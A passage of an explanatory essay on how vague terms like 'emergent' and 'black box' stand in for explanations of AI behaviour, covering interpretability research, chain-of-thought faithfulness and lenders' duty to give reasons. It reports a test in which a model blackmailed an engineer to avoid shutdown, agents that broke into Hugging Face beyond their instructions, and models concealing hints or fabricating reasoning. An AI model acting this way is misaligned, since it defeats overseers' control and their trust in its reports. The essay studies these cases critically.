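- the phenomenon is as mysterious afterwards as it was before.

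The first sign is the most important. It defines a *pseudo-explanation*, a phrase that sounds like an explanation but does not change what anyone should expect. The last sign is less reliable. Yudkowsky wrote elsewhere that solving a mystery should make it feel less confusing. It usually does, but quantum mechanics is an exception.

In a companion essay he calls a phrase a *semantic stopsign* if people treat it as a signal to stop thinking. The same phrase may be a stopsign in one conversation and not in another, depending on whether the speaker considers the obvious next question. For example, "the calculation is too complicated" is not a stopsign if the bank then reruns SmartCredit without Lucie's late payments.

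### Claims that nothing can count against

Some claims survive criticism because their supporters have protected them from it. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman study this in *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* (2011). An *immunising strategy* is an argument brought in from outside a belief system to protect it from evidence or criticism. An *epistemic defence mechanism* has the same effect but is part of the belief system. For example, if believers in telepathy hold that a sceptic in the room disrupts it, every failure in front of a sceptic fits their belief.

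*Here be Dragons* (Boudry, 2011) sorts these devices into five types: shifting the meaning of a claim, fitting the explanation to the outcome afterwards, suspecting a conspiracy, changing the rules of the argument, and relying on an escape clause that nobody had noticed.

Shifts of meaning do the most harm in talk about AI. Boudry and Braeckman borrow the philosopher Nicholas Shackel's comparison to a medieval castle with a stone tower, the *motte*, and open land around it, the *bailey*. The bailey stands for an attractive claim that is hard to defend, and the motte for a less interesting claim that is easy to defend. A speaker prefers to make the first claim but falls back on the second when challenged. For example, someone might tell an audience that "AI is beyond human understanding" but tell a critic only that "nobody has yet traced every step of the calculation", which does not defend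 the original claim.

People also often fit explanations to results after seeing them. An enthusiast who claims that a model has a hidden ability can say that passing a test reveals the ability and that failing it means the model was concealing the ability, so neither result counts against the claim. Models might really conceal abilities, so the claim deserves a test. The enthusiast could predict in advance that briefly training the model on a few correct answers should bring the ability out, and agree to drop the claim if it doesn't.

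This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because a speaker can switch between two senses of "understand" without realising that they differ.

### "Emergent", "black box" and "hallucination"

The three terms that people most often use in place of explanations are "emergent", "black box" and "hallucination". People can also use all three to make claims that evidence could refute, although critics sometimes want to ban such terms.

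In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei calls the mechanisms inside a model "emergent", meaning that they grew during training and nobody designed them. He contrasts this with a food delivery app, which lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. If he is right, an engineer who searches the model's code for a rule about tipping should find none.

Researchers also call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. This claim can be misleading, depending on how the test assigns marks. Suppose an answer has ten digits, a model has the same chance of getting each digit right, and the test gives a mark only if all ten are right. A small model that gets 50% of digits right will score about 0.1%, a medium one at 80% will score about 11%, and a large one at 95% will score about 60%. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although the accuracy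 per digit improved steadily. Anyone can check for this by marking the digits separately.

"The agents broke into Hugging Face because of emergent behaviour" is a pseudo-explanation. In another 2007 essay, *The Futility of Emergence*, Yudkowsky suggests deleting the word "emergent" from a sentence to see whether the meaning changes. Deleting it here leaves "the agents broke into Hugging Face because of behaviour".

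A black box is something whose inputs and outputs people can see, but not what happens in between. A speaker can make the phrase testable by adding who cannot see inside and what they lack. For most outside researchers, Claude is a black box because Anthropic keeps its weights private. Amodei recalls that for decades people believed the stronger claim that nobody could ever make sense of a network's internals, even with the weights. That belief implied that attempts to trace a model's steps would fail, so it could be refuted. The Texas features that led a model from Dallas to Austin count against it. But "Lucie scored 550 because SmartCredit is a black box" explains nothing, since the bank could have said the same about a score of 700.

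A model *hallucinates*, in developers' jargon, when it presents something false or unsupported as fact. Anybody with the documents can check the statement "This model adds a claim that is not in the document to 40 of every 1,000 summaries." The word can also introduce a real explanation. Suppose a correct answer earns one point in training, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with a 20% chance of guessing right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing, so training will favour guesses. If a wrong answer loses a point instead, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average, and the model should learn to make up less.

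Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tends by default to say that it does not know, and that features for familiar names suppress this tendency. If a name is familiar but the model lacks the relevant fact, the suppression can lead it to make up an answer.

A lawyer who asks why a chatbot made up a court case might be told that it "hallucinated". This only restates what the lawyer already knew. The word also makes the invention sound like an illness, when it may have resulted from how somebody chose to score the model's answers.

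### Enchanted determinism

The best-known version of the charge that mystery shields developers from blame is in Campolo and Crawford's *Enchanted Determinism* (2020). They use the title phrase for a way of talking about deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, that presents the systems as magical and beyond present science but also accurate enough to reveal a person's character, emotions or identity. Campolo and Crawford argue that this combination gives developers power without responsibility. Developers can take credit for the accuracy and, if the system harms someone, say they could not have known it would.

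The word "enchanted" alludes to the sociologist Max Weber, who described the modern world as disenchanted because people believe that they can, in principle, master everything by calculation. Deep learning consists entirely of calculation, yet some experts in the field call it magic. Campolo and Crawford stress that this differs from ordinary hype, which covers up a product's failures, because enchanted talk is most common when the systems succeed.

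Campolo and Crawford discuss the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The program's 37th move in the second game astonished spectators. Lee said he was speechless, and a reporter called the move beautiful. Campolo and Crawford reply that the program was not a genius but was doing mathematical optimisation on a scale that humans cannot match. That is a fair answer to the awe, but it explains the move no better than "genius" does. The same optimisation produced AlphaGo's dullest moves, so citing it doesn't explain why the program played there rather than where the professionals expected.

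Their second case is more serious. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that a system could tell gay from straight men 81% of the time, and gay from straight women 71% of the time, using photographs from a dating website. Human judges managed 61% and 54%. One network turned each face into 4,096 numbers, which a simple statistical model used to classify it. Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive or interpret, and suggested that hormones before birth might shape both facial features and sexual orientation.

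The phrase "more than the human brain can interpret" is close to a claim that the question is closed, and the figures do not support that claim. The system might have relied on things people can interpret, such as grooming, glasses or the angle at which dating-site users like to photograph themselves. Researchers could test this with photographs taken under identical conditions. Campolo and Crawford object that in such studies a high accuracy score replaces a causal explanation and draws attention away from the data and from whether anyone should build the system.

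They are more convincing about the use of magical language than about its effects. AlphaGo's move harmed nobody. Wang and Kosinski defended themselves by saying that governments and companies might already be using such classifiers and that the public should know the risk, not by pleading ignorance. Magical language also doesn't always favour developers. Ali Rahimi, then at Google, compared machine learning to alchemy to criticise its lack of theory, and wanted the field to do better.

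Other critics have extended the charge. According to *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024), hype allows AI's proponents to claim that they have built something of great power over which they have no responsibility or control. Thomasen and Kellen (2025), in *Smoke & Mirrors*, report the further criticism that people use claims of magic strategically, to avoid legal or moral responsibility. "Strategically" is a claim about motives, and evidence for it might be a company that tells regulators its system is inscrutable and tells customers that it knows exactly why the system works. The critics do not really need the motive. A shield can protect people who never meant to hide behind it, as long as others stop asking about the decisions those people made. (Whether the law accepts the excuse is a separate matter, for a later section.)

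### Salvaggio's answer to Amodei

In June 2025, the writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio applied the charge to Amodei's statement, made two months earlier, that people outside the field are right to be alarmed that developers do not understand their own creations. In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) agrees that Amodei is describing a real problem. He says one result is that engineers cannot edit a model precisely.

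Salvaggio objects that "black box" has come to cover much more than this. He lists the system prompt, the training data, the criteria a company uses to judge that data, and its rules for altering a user's text before it reaches the model or a reply before it reaches the user. People chose all of these and could describe them, and he calls them design decisions.

Salvaggio gives the example of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk had promised would seek the maximum truth. Salvaggio says it was a standard language model whose distinctive manner came from a plain-English sentence in its hidden prompt, which told it to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. A user who didn't know about that sentence might have attributed Grok's manner to the mysteries of neural networks.

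The mechanism inside a model is largely an open question, while companies often withhold the items on Salvaggio's list. When one phrase covers both, a company's honest excuse for not explaining the mechanism can seem to cover what it withholds. The distinction matters in practice, because OpenAI traced the goblins to its own reward scores without any account of the mechanism. Salvaggio adds that activists who complained about black boxes years ago wanted to know what data and procedures banks were using to decide on loans, not how the mathematics worked.

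Salvaggio makes the same point against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman had said that nobody understands a brain neuron by neuron, yet we can still ask people to follow rules and explain themselves. Salvaggio accepts the comparison but replies that outsiders do not know which rules the models follow, and that this is the companies' policy decision.

### What the admission is for

Amodei accompanies his admission with what Peirce asked for, a dated statement of ignorance and a plan for reducing it. Most of his essay argues for research on mechanisms, with dates attached. Anthropic's goal was to have interpretability reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, and he bet that within five to ten years it would work like an MRI scan. He also describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with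 the help of interpretability tools.

An admission like this can also hurt the person who makes it. Amodei writes that customers avoid such models in high-stakes finance because nobody can set firm limits on their errors, and that the law can rule them out for mortgage decisions. American Scientist adds that people cannot repair a technology they do not understand. Salvaggio partly agrees, saying that without awe, a lack of control just makes a system shoddy. The admission therefore protects a company only from people who are already impressed.

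*Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), published the day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, quotes Altman's remark that AI is becoming extremely capable and that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". This is the kind of statement the critics describe, because Altman advertises the product's power while saying that nobody is in a position to know what it will do. In the same week Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests models, wrote that auditing them was getting really hard and would need new techniques, perhaps ones based on interpretability. He also admitted ignorance, but he identified the task that was becoming difficult and what might help.

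Amodei's essay is also partly self-interested. He hopes Anthropic's research will give the company a commercial advantage wherever customers want explanations. He argues that governments should not yet require companies to inspect their models' internals, because nobody knows what such a law should specify. He does support a law requiring companies to disclose their safety and security practices, but that is narrower than the disclosure of prompts and training data that Salvaggio wants.

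At one point Amodei's argument comes close to an immunising strategy. He writes that nobody has solid real-world evidence of models that deceive people or seek power, because researchers cannot catch the models thinking such thoughts. If that were the whole argument, a lack of evidence could never count against the danger. He avoids this by naming a method, better interpretability, that could produce the evidence or fail to. Even without better interpretability, investigators have since found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote that they were exceeding their instructions, which is some evidence but does not prove that they wanted power.

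He also calls the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", which is doubtful. The drug company Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and the pharmacologist John Vane worked out its main mechanism in 1971. In the 72 years between, doctors could still record which patients it helped or harmed. A company can find out what its product does without knowing how it works, and selling something it does not understand gives it more reason to test the effects.

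### Frequency as a pseudo-explanation

Salvaggio's own account of language models is too simple. He writes that "what appears most often in the dataset happens most often in the model's text". Frequency in the data is sometimes a good guide, as with GPT-4, which counted 30 letters far more reliably than 29. But most long prompts have never occurred before, so the data don't show what most often follows them. The model has to generalise, and Salvaggio's account doesn't explain how.

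Frequency also fails to predict some results of changing a model's internals. Swapping the Texas features for California ones changed the answer about Dallas, although the prompt and the training data stayed the same. Amodei mentions another result from the same research, that the model plans ahead for rhymes. Features for a possible last word were already active before the model began the second line of a couplet, and suppressing them made it write a line that ended differently. Later training can also override frequency, which is how a rare word like "goblin" became a habit.

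Salvaggio could reply that he meant something broader, that everything a model writes follows statistical patterns in its data, training and prompt. This is true, but it would be true whatever the model wrote. The critic can therefore also retreat from a strong claim to a weak one. "It is only statistics" sounds as if it removes the mystery, but defended this way it excludes almost nothing. He also says confidently that a model makes no moral inference, although that depends partly on internal workings that he agrees nobody understands well.

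Salvaggio's explanation of one famous result is better than his general theory. Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at an invented company. Emails in the prompt revealed that an engineer planned to shut the model down and implied that he was cheating on his spouse. The model threatened to blackmail him in 84% of runs. Salvaggio points out, as Anthropic did, that the prompt left only two options, blackmail or accepting the shutdown. He calls the outcome inevitable, although the model made no such threat in 16% of runs. But the idea that the narrow choice produced the threats is a proper explanation, because it implies that a wider choice would produce fewer threats.

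### Two statements about one failure

Suppose two spokespeople had to explain the blackmail result on the day it appeared. The first might say, "This was an emergent behaviour of a system whose inner workings are a black box." The second might say, "The model threatened blackmail in 84% of runs of a test we wrote. Our prompt mentioned an affair and a planned shutdown, and left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting the shutdown. We do not know which of these details mattered, or what in its training made the model respond as it did. We will vary the details one at a time and publish the prompts and results."

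Both are admissions of ignorance, and neither contains anything false. We can compare them by what each leads us to expect if someone changes the test and reruns it. For example, the new test could add a third option, such as an appeal to the engineer's manager, or it could keep the affair but remove the planned shutdown.

| Proposed cause | Blackmail if there is a third option | Blackmail if there is no shutdown |
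|---|---|---|
| The prompt forced a choice between two extremes | falls | falls |
| The model acts to stay in operation, by whatever means work best | stays high | falls |
| A compromising secret prompts the model to continue a blackmail story | stays high | stays high |
| "Emergent behaviour of a black box" | anything | anything |

With 100 runs of each version, a true rate of 84% would usually produce between 77 and 91 threats, so a fall to 50 would be unlikely to be due to chance. The causes in the first three rows could also act together, or all be wrong, and the results might then not clearly match any of them. Those results would still be informative, whereas the first spokesperson's statement is consistent with any result.

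The first statement also doesn't mention who was responsible and says only that a behaviour emerged. The second says that the company wrote the prompt, chose to leave out a third option and trained the model. A critic could use each of these facts against the company, for instance by asking why the test was so contrived, or why the company released a model that had behaved this way in the test.

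## When a false explanation is worse than an admission of ignorance

Suppose the company behind the blackmail test had said that the model threatened the engineer because the prompt mentioned an affair, when in fact the model would use any means to stay in operation. The company might have removed secrets from its tests, seen the threats stop, and released a model that resisted shutdown in other ways. If the company had instead admitted that it didn't know why the model made the threat, its engineers would have kept looking for the cause.

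A false explanation can still help investigators if it is specific enough to test. For example, early reports said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions, and investigators could check that claim against the transcripts. A false explanation does harm when people act on it untested because it sounds right. Explanations of AI systems can sound right for reasons that have little to do with whether they are true.

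### Claude's account of how it adds

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, it answered 95. They asked how it got that answer, and it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This is the method schools teach, and it gives the right answer.

Circuit tracing revealed a different method. One group of features estimated the sum at about 92. In parallel, another group worked out the last digit from a kind of memorised table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers found the same features when they traced the answer again in the longer conversation, where they had asked for an explanation.

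"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" suggests that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. Its training text contains many explanations of carrying the 1, so it writes one when asked. The parallel routes it uses to add developed because they produced correct sums. A model that really did carry the 1 would presumably have given the same explanation, so the explanation is almost no evidence of how this one adds.

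A chain of thought, which the model writes before its answer, is sometimes more reliable. In a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was taking the square root of 64, and its features matched that step. In another problem, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out directly. In one run it claimed to have used a calculator, although it didn't have one.

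In another run, the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model had to find a cosine and then multiply it by 5. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5, although the true value in radians is about 0.76. The features showed that the model was working backwards from the user's answer. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the chain of thought changed to reach that one. In the square-root problem, a different suggestion did not change the result.

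### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can also catch such omissions without looking inside the model. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a more detailed chain of thought is not necessarily more accurate. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make models rely more on hints, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

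Young gave a similar test to 12 models with public weights, some of them from early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs across all the models. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a newer relative of DeepSeek-R1. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did.

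These rates are approximate. Three automatic methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little, but the gap between 40% and 90% is too large to dismiss.

This gap matters when a chain of thought does not mention a hint. Suppose a hint changes 40 of every 100 answers, and a model never mentions a hint that made no difference. If the model acknowledges 25% of the hints that did, 10 chains will mention the hint and 90 will not, and the hint will have changed the answer in 30 of those 90. Finding no mention of the hint should therefore lower our estimate of the chance that it mattered only from 40% to 33%. For a model that acknowledges 90%, the estimate would fall to about 6% (4 in 64).

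The rate also depends on the type of hint. The models Young tested acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that appealed to someone's stated opinion. He also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, which tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. A model that reports one influence may therefore leave out another.

Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint internally and systematically suppress it in their answers. "Suppress" may be too strong, because final answers are usually much shorter and omit most of the reasoning. A keyword may also appear in a passage that rejects the hint. But the figures suggest that someone who sees only the answer will usually not learn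 about the hint.

Chains of thought can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse. Each argument might persuade a reader who saw only that one. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

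These results affect how much we can conclude from the Hugging Face transcripts. Many agents wrote that they wanted to learn how the scorer worked, which is fairly good evidence that this motive influenced them. If their chains of thought don't mention some other motive, that is weaker evidence that it played no part. Nobody has published a rate of acknowledgement for HPIM, so we cannot say how much weaker.

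### Meaning in random networks

Researchers' own tools can also mislead them. In 2009 a team of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found brain areas whose activity seemed related to the photographs.

The team had tested many small regions without correcting for chance results. If a scan covers 10,000 regions, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by chance, about 500 will pass even if the brain is dead. Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on neural networks has a similar problem.

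A network with random weights can serve the same purpose as the salmon, because it has learned nothing. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues used such networks to check saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. Some of the maps still looked plausible after the researchers randomised the weights. A map that barely changes when the network's learning is erased can't be a good guide to what the network learned. It may just be highlighting the edges of objects, which don't depend on the network.

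In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders, the tool OpenAI used to find the "toxic persona". They trained autoencoders on models of up to 7 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers with the same average and spread. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model described the feature based on passages that activated it, then used the description to judge which words in other passages had activated the feature.

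The descriptions often scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially with larger models. As a control, the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

The descriptions of the random networks may have been true. A random network still passes on information about which word it received, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active whenever the word is "knife". It would be a mistake to conclude that training created the feature, or that the network uses it for anything. Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores didn't reflect. In the later layers of trained networks, features were active for a wider variety of words, which suggests that they represented something more abstract.

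In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations generated from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they knew what a good autoencoder should find. In a more realistic version of the test, some features were much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs then recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, because they had found the most common features.

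They then trained autoencoders on real language models but kept part of each one at or near its random starting values. On a test of how well a language model could describe their features, these partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 and fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of whether researchers could use the features to make precise changes to the model, the partly random ones scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. This is weaker evidence against autoencoders than the scores suggest, because the rest of each partly random autoencoder could still learn. But it shows that a good score doesn't establish that an autoencoder has found the units a model uses.

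The last pair of scores also limits what steering can show. If adding a feature's direction makes a model malicious, the direction has that effect whatever the researchers call it. The effect alone does not show that the model normally uses the direction, or that other directions wouldn't do the same. One of the later studies of the persona therefore compared its directions with random ones.

### "It only predicts the next word"

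Sceptics' explanations can also mislead. People often say that a language model "only predicts the next word", which is close to the truth as a description of its output.

When Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it answered "pickleball", although it apparently had no information about him. In the training text, a sentence that begins like this usually continues with a sport, so a system trained to continue text will produce the name of a sport rather than an admission of ignorance.

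However, when the researchers put the question to the same model as a user's message, its reply was an apology for not finding a record of such a person. The model produced both replies one token at a time, so next-word prediction can't explain why it guessed in one case and declined in the other. The explanation is its later training, which taught it to avoid guessing when it answers as an assistant.

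"Only" may also mean that the model never looks further ahead than the next word. This claim is testable, and the model's planning of rhymes counts against it. When the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" just before the second line of 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended that line with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, so the model may sometimes improvise, or their method may have missed some of the planning.

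Someone who believes that a model cannot plan because it "only predicts the next word" may not check whether it plans, and so may stop asking questions as early as someone who is in awe of it.

### Tests that an explanation can pass

The failure of so many convincing explanations might suggest that nobody can ever claim to understand an AI system. An opinion article in Mint comes close to this view. It compares an explanation in words to the shadow of a hand, which loses a dimension, and says that models' accounts of themselves are often just what people want to hear. It recommends that we stop asking AI to explain itself and instead check that its actions stay within set limits.

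Such limits are useful, and people can enforce them without knowing why a system does what it does. But a limit covers only what somebody thought to forbid, and engineers can't work out how to prevent the next breach just from knowing that a system broke it. The objection also casts doubt on explanations too broadly, because researchers exposed the bad ones by testing them, and a good explanation can pass the same tests.

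One test of an explanation is whether it holds for cases nobody used to construct it. If Claude 3.5 Haiku has a memorised entry for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, it should also use that entry outside arithmetic exercises. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for this entry active when the model was completing the year in a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). The researchers found this example by looking through texts in which the feature was active, so it is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been.

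Another test is to alter the supposed cause. The researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9. Since 9 + 9 = 18, the year should then end in 8, and the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. The hint studies apply the same test from outside the network, by adding a hint and checking whether the answer changes.

An explanation should also do better on the trained network than on random ones. Méloux and colleagues suggest applying the same method to B random networks and counting the number, k, that score at least as well as the trained one. If training made no difference, the probability of a result this good would be about

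p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 1%. If 20 match it, p is 21/101, or about 21%, and the finding could easily be an accident. Even 20 random networks are enough to get below the usual 5% threshold if none of them matches, since 1/21 is about 4.8%. The test takes fairly little compute because randomising the weights requires no new training.

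Méloux and colleagues tested BERT, a language model from Google. They trained a *probe*, a simple statistical model that reads a property from a network's activations, to tell whether film reviews were positive. At every layer, the probe did much better than guessing. But probes trained on 100 random versions of BERT also did well, and no layer of the real one was clearly better. Without that comparison, a researcher might have concluded that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. The experiment failed to show this, though it did not rule it out.

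Earlier researchers had reported that language models represent where places are in the world, and this second finding passed the test. Méloux and colleagues trained probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations that place names produced in a small model, Pythia-160m. The codes for the words, before any layer had processed them, accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the final layer the difference was far too large to be luck. The model's layers had therefore learned something about geography, though much less than a comparison with guessing would have suggested.

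Even if an explanation passes all these tests, a competing explanation may pass them too, because one network can run several mechanisms at once.

### How much an explanation covers

The shadow of a hand loses information, as the article in Mint points out, but it can still show correctly how many fingers someone is holding up. It misleads only people who take it for the whole hand. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends a similar idea, *bounded factivity*, which holds that an approximate explanation can be true within limits if the people who offer it state those limits and test it within them.

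Oh compares such explanations with those of human experts, who often make good decisions but reconstruct their reasons afterwards. People trust the experts because of their results. This is a good argument for relying on a system's decisions when it has a strong record, but not for relying on its explanations, which need their own record of accuracy. For example, Claude correctly answered 95 but gave an incorrect account of how it got there.

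Oh's argument covers models that scientists use to study the world, such as those that predict protein structures, but not systems that generate text. The limits of an explanation are harder to state for a chatbot, because people can ask it almost anything. An explanation that holds for short questions in English may fail in a long conversation, so researchers need to say which kinds of input they tested.

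Research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers found that it combines a rough total with a memorised last digit. The researchers confirmed the part about the last digit by swapping features in a citation, and the model's answer changed as they expected. But when they published this in March 2025, they did not know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

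## Whether those responsible may plead ignorance

A bank that cannot explain why SmartCredit refused Lucie a mortgage may still owe her an explanation, and knowing the reason would not by itself oblige the bank to tell her. A decision is unexplained if people have not found out why it was made, but whether anyone is excused depends on what they had a duty to know, test or disclose. In criticising enchanted determinism, Campolo and Crawford complained that developers treat the lack of an explanation as an excuse.

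### What could replace a mechanism

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors often can't explain how their treatments work either. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without an agreed account of how it works, and London thinks this is justified because there is good evidence that it helps. He also thinks that plausible mechanisms can mislead doctors. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often come before sudden death. When researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo.

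London would accept evidence that a system works in place of an explanation of how it works, provided the system was tested on the task and the kinds of patients doctors will use it for. By this standard, a hospital is excused for not knowing how its software reads scans, but not for failing to check how often the software is wrong.

The comparison with medicine is less helpful for some AI systems. A drug is the same molecule every year, but a company may replace a chat model within months, and people use it for tasks nobody tested it on. With lending, the problem is that a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If SmartCredit wrongly turned away thousands of reliable people, the bank's repayment records would not show it. To get evidence comparable to a drug trial's, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants SmartCredit rejected.

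In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should make high-stakes decisions with models that are interpretable from the start, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard. Explaining a black box afterwards usually means building a simpler model that imitates it. The simpler model must sometimes give a different answer, because otherwise it could replace the original. Suppose a bank's network refuses 10,000 loans and the simpler model agrees with 9,000 of those refusals. It would have approved the other 1,000 loans, so it can't explain why the network refused them. Even where the two models agree, they may do so for different reasons.

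Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate than opaque ones, at least for data that comes in meaningful columns such as age and income. One of her example models predicts that defendants will be arrested again within two years if they are men aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or have more than three previous offences at any age. She reports that these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts use and whose formula is secret. The rules may be unfair because they use age and sex, but anyone can see this and object.

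She proposes that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A developer who wants to use a black box would therefore need to show that they had seriously tried and failed to build an interpretable model of the same quality. This requirement seems reasonable for models that decide on loans. It is less useful for chatbots, because nobody has built a fully interpretable model that can hold a conversation as Claude does.

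In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether interpretability is the right thing to demand. She argues that people want it as a means to other goals, such as having good reason to believe a system's output or preventing discrimination, and that they should state those goals and look for the best way to reach them. On her view, people could use a record of a system's errors to judge its reliability, and could check for discrimination by comparing how it treats different groups and studying its training data. A bank could make that comparison without understanding the network, and might learn more from it than from a diagram of the layers.

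However, some goals require an explanation of the individual case. If Lucie wants to contest her refusal, she has to know which facts to dispute. She can't learn from a 2% error rate whether her refusal was one of the errors. But she only needs to know which facts about her led to the refusal, not how the whole mechanism works.

### US lenders' duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics, and requires them to give rejected applicants specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must state the principal reasons and cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The duty is meant to discourage discrimination and help people correct mistakes or improve their credit.

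The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, applied this duty to AI in a circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). The bureau wrote that lenders may not use a complex algorithm that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is "not a cognizable defense".

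The CFPB withdrew this circular on May 12, 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reports in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the withdrawal notice covered 67 documents and gave as its general reason the agency's policy of no longer issuing guidance. The group reads the notice as not questioning the content of any of the documents. The law firm Venable says in *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) that some of the withdrawn positions may have gone beyond the law, but warns lenders that other regulators, plaintiffs and courts may have adopted them.

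The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, not from the circular. The CFPB has since changed Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026, but none of the three major changes listed in the NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* concerns that duty. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, still requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and a lender that cannot identify these factors cannot meet the requirement. Ignorance is therefore still no defence, although the circular's withdrawal removed an official statement to that effect and may have made federal enforcement less likely.

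One of the 2026 changes affects the kind of evidence Krishnan recommends. Under the new rule's interpretation, the Act does not cover practices that are neutral on their face but harm one group more than another, so comparing refusal rates would not be enough to show that a lender broke the Act. The reasons lenders give may then become more important as evidence of how they treat people.

Under the official interpretation, a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. But the lender must name each principal factor, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile". If one of the main reasons for Lucie's refusal was that she follows fans of French film on Twitter, a US bank would have to tell her so.

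### The €10 phone contract

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and said it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. But the information she received suggested that her credit was very good, which could not explain the refusal. Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy protected it from having to disclose more.

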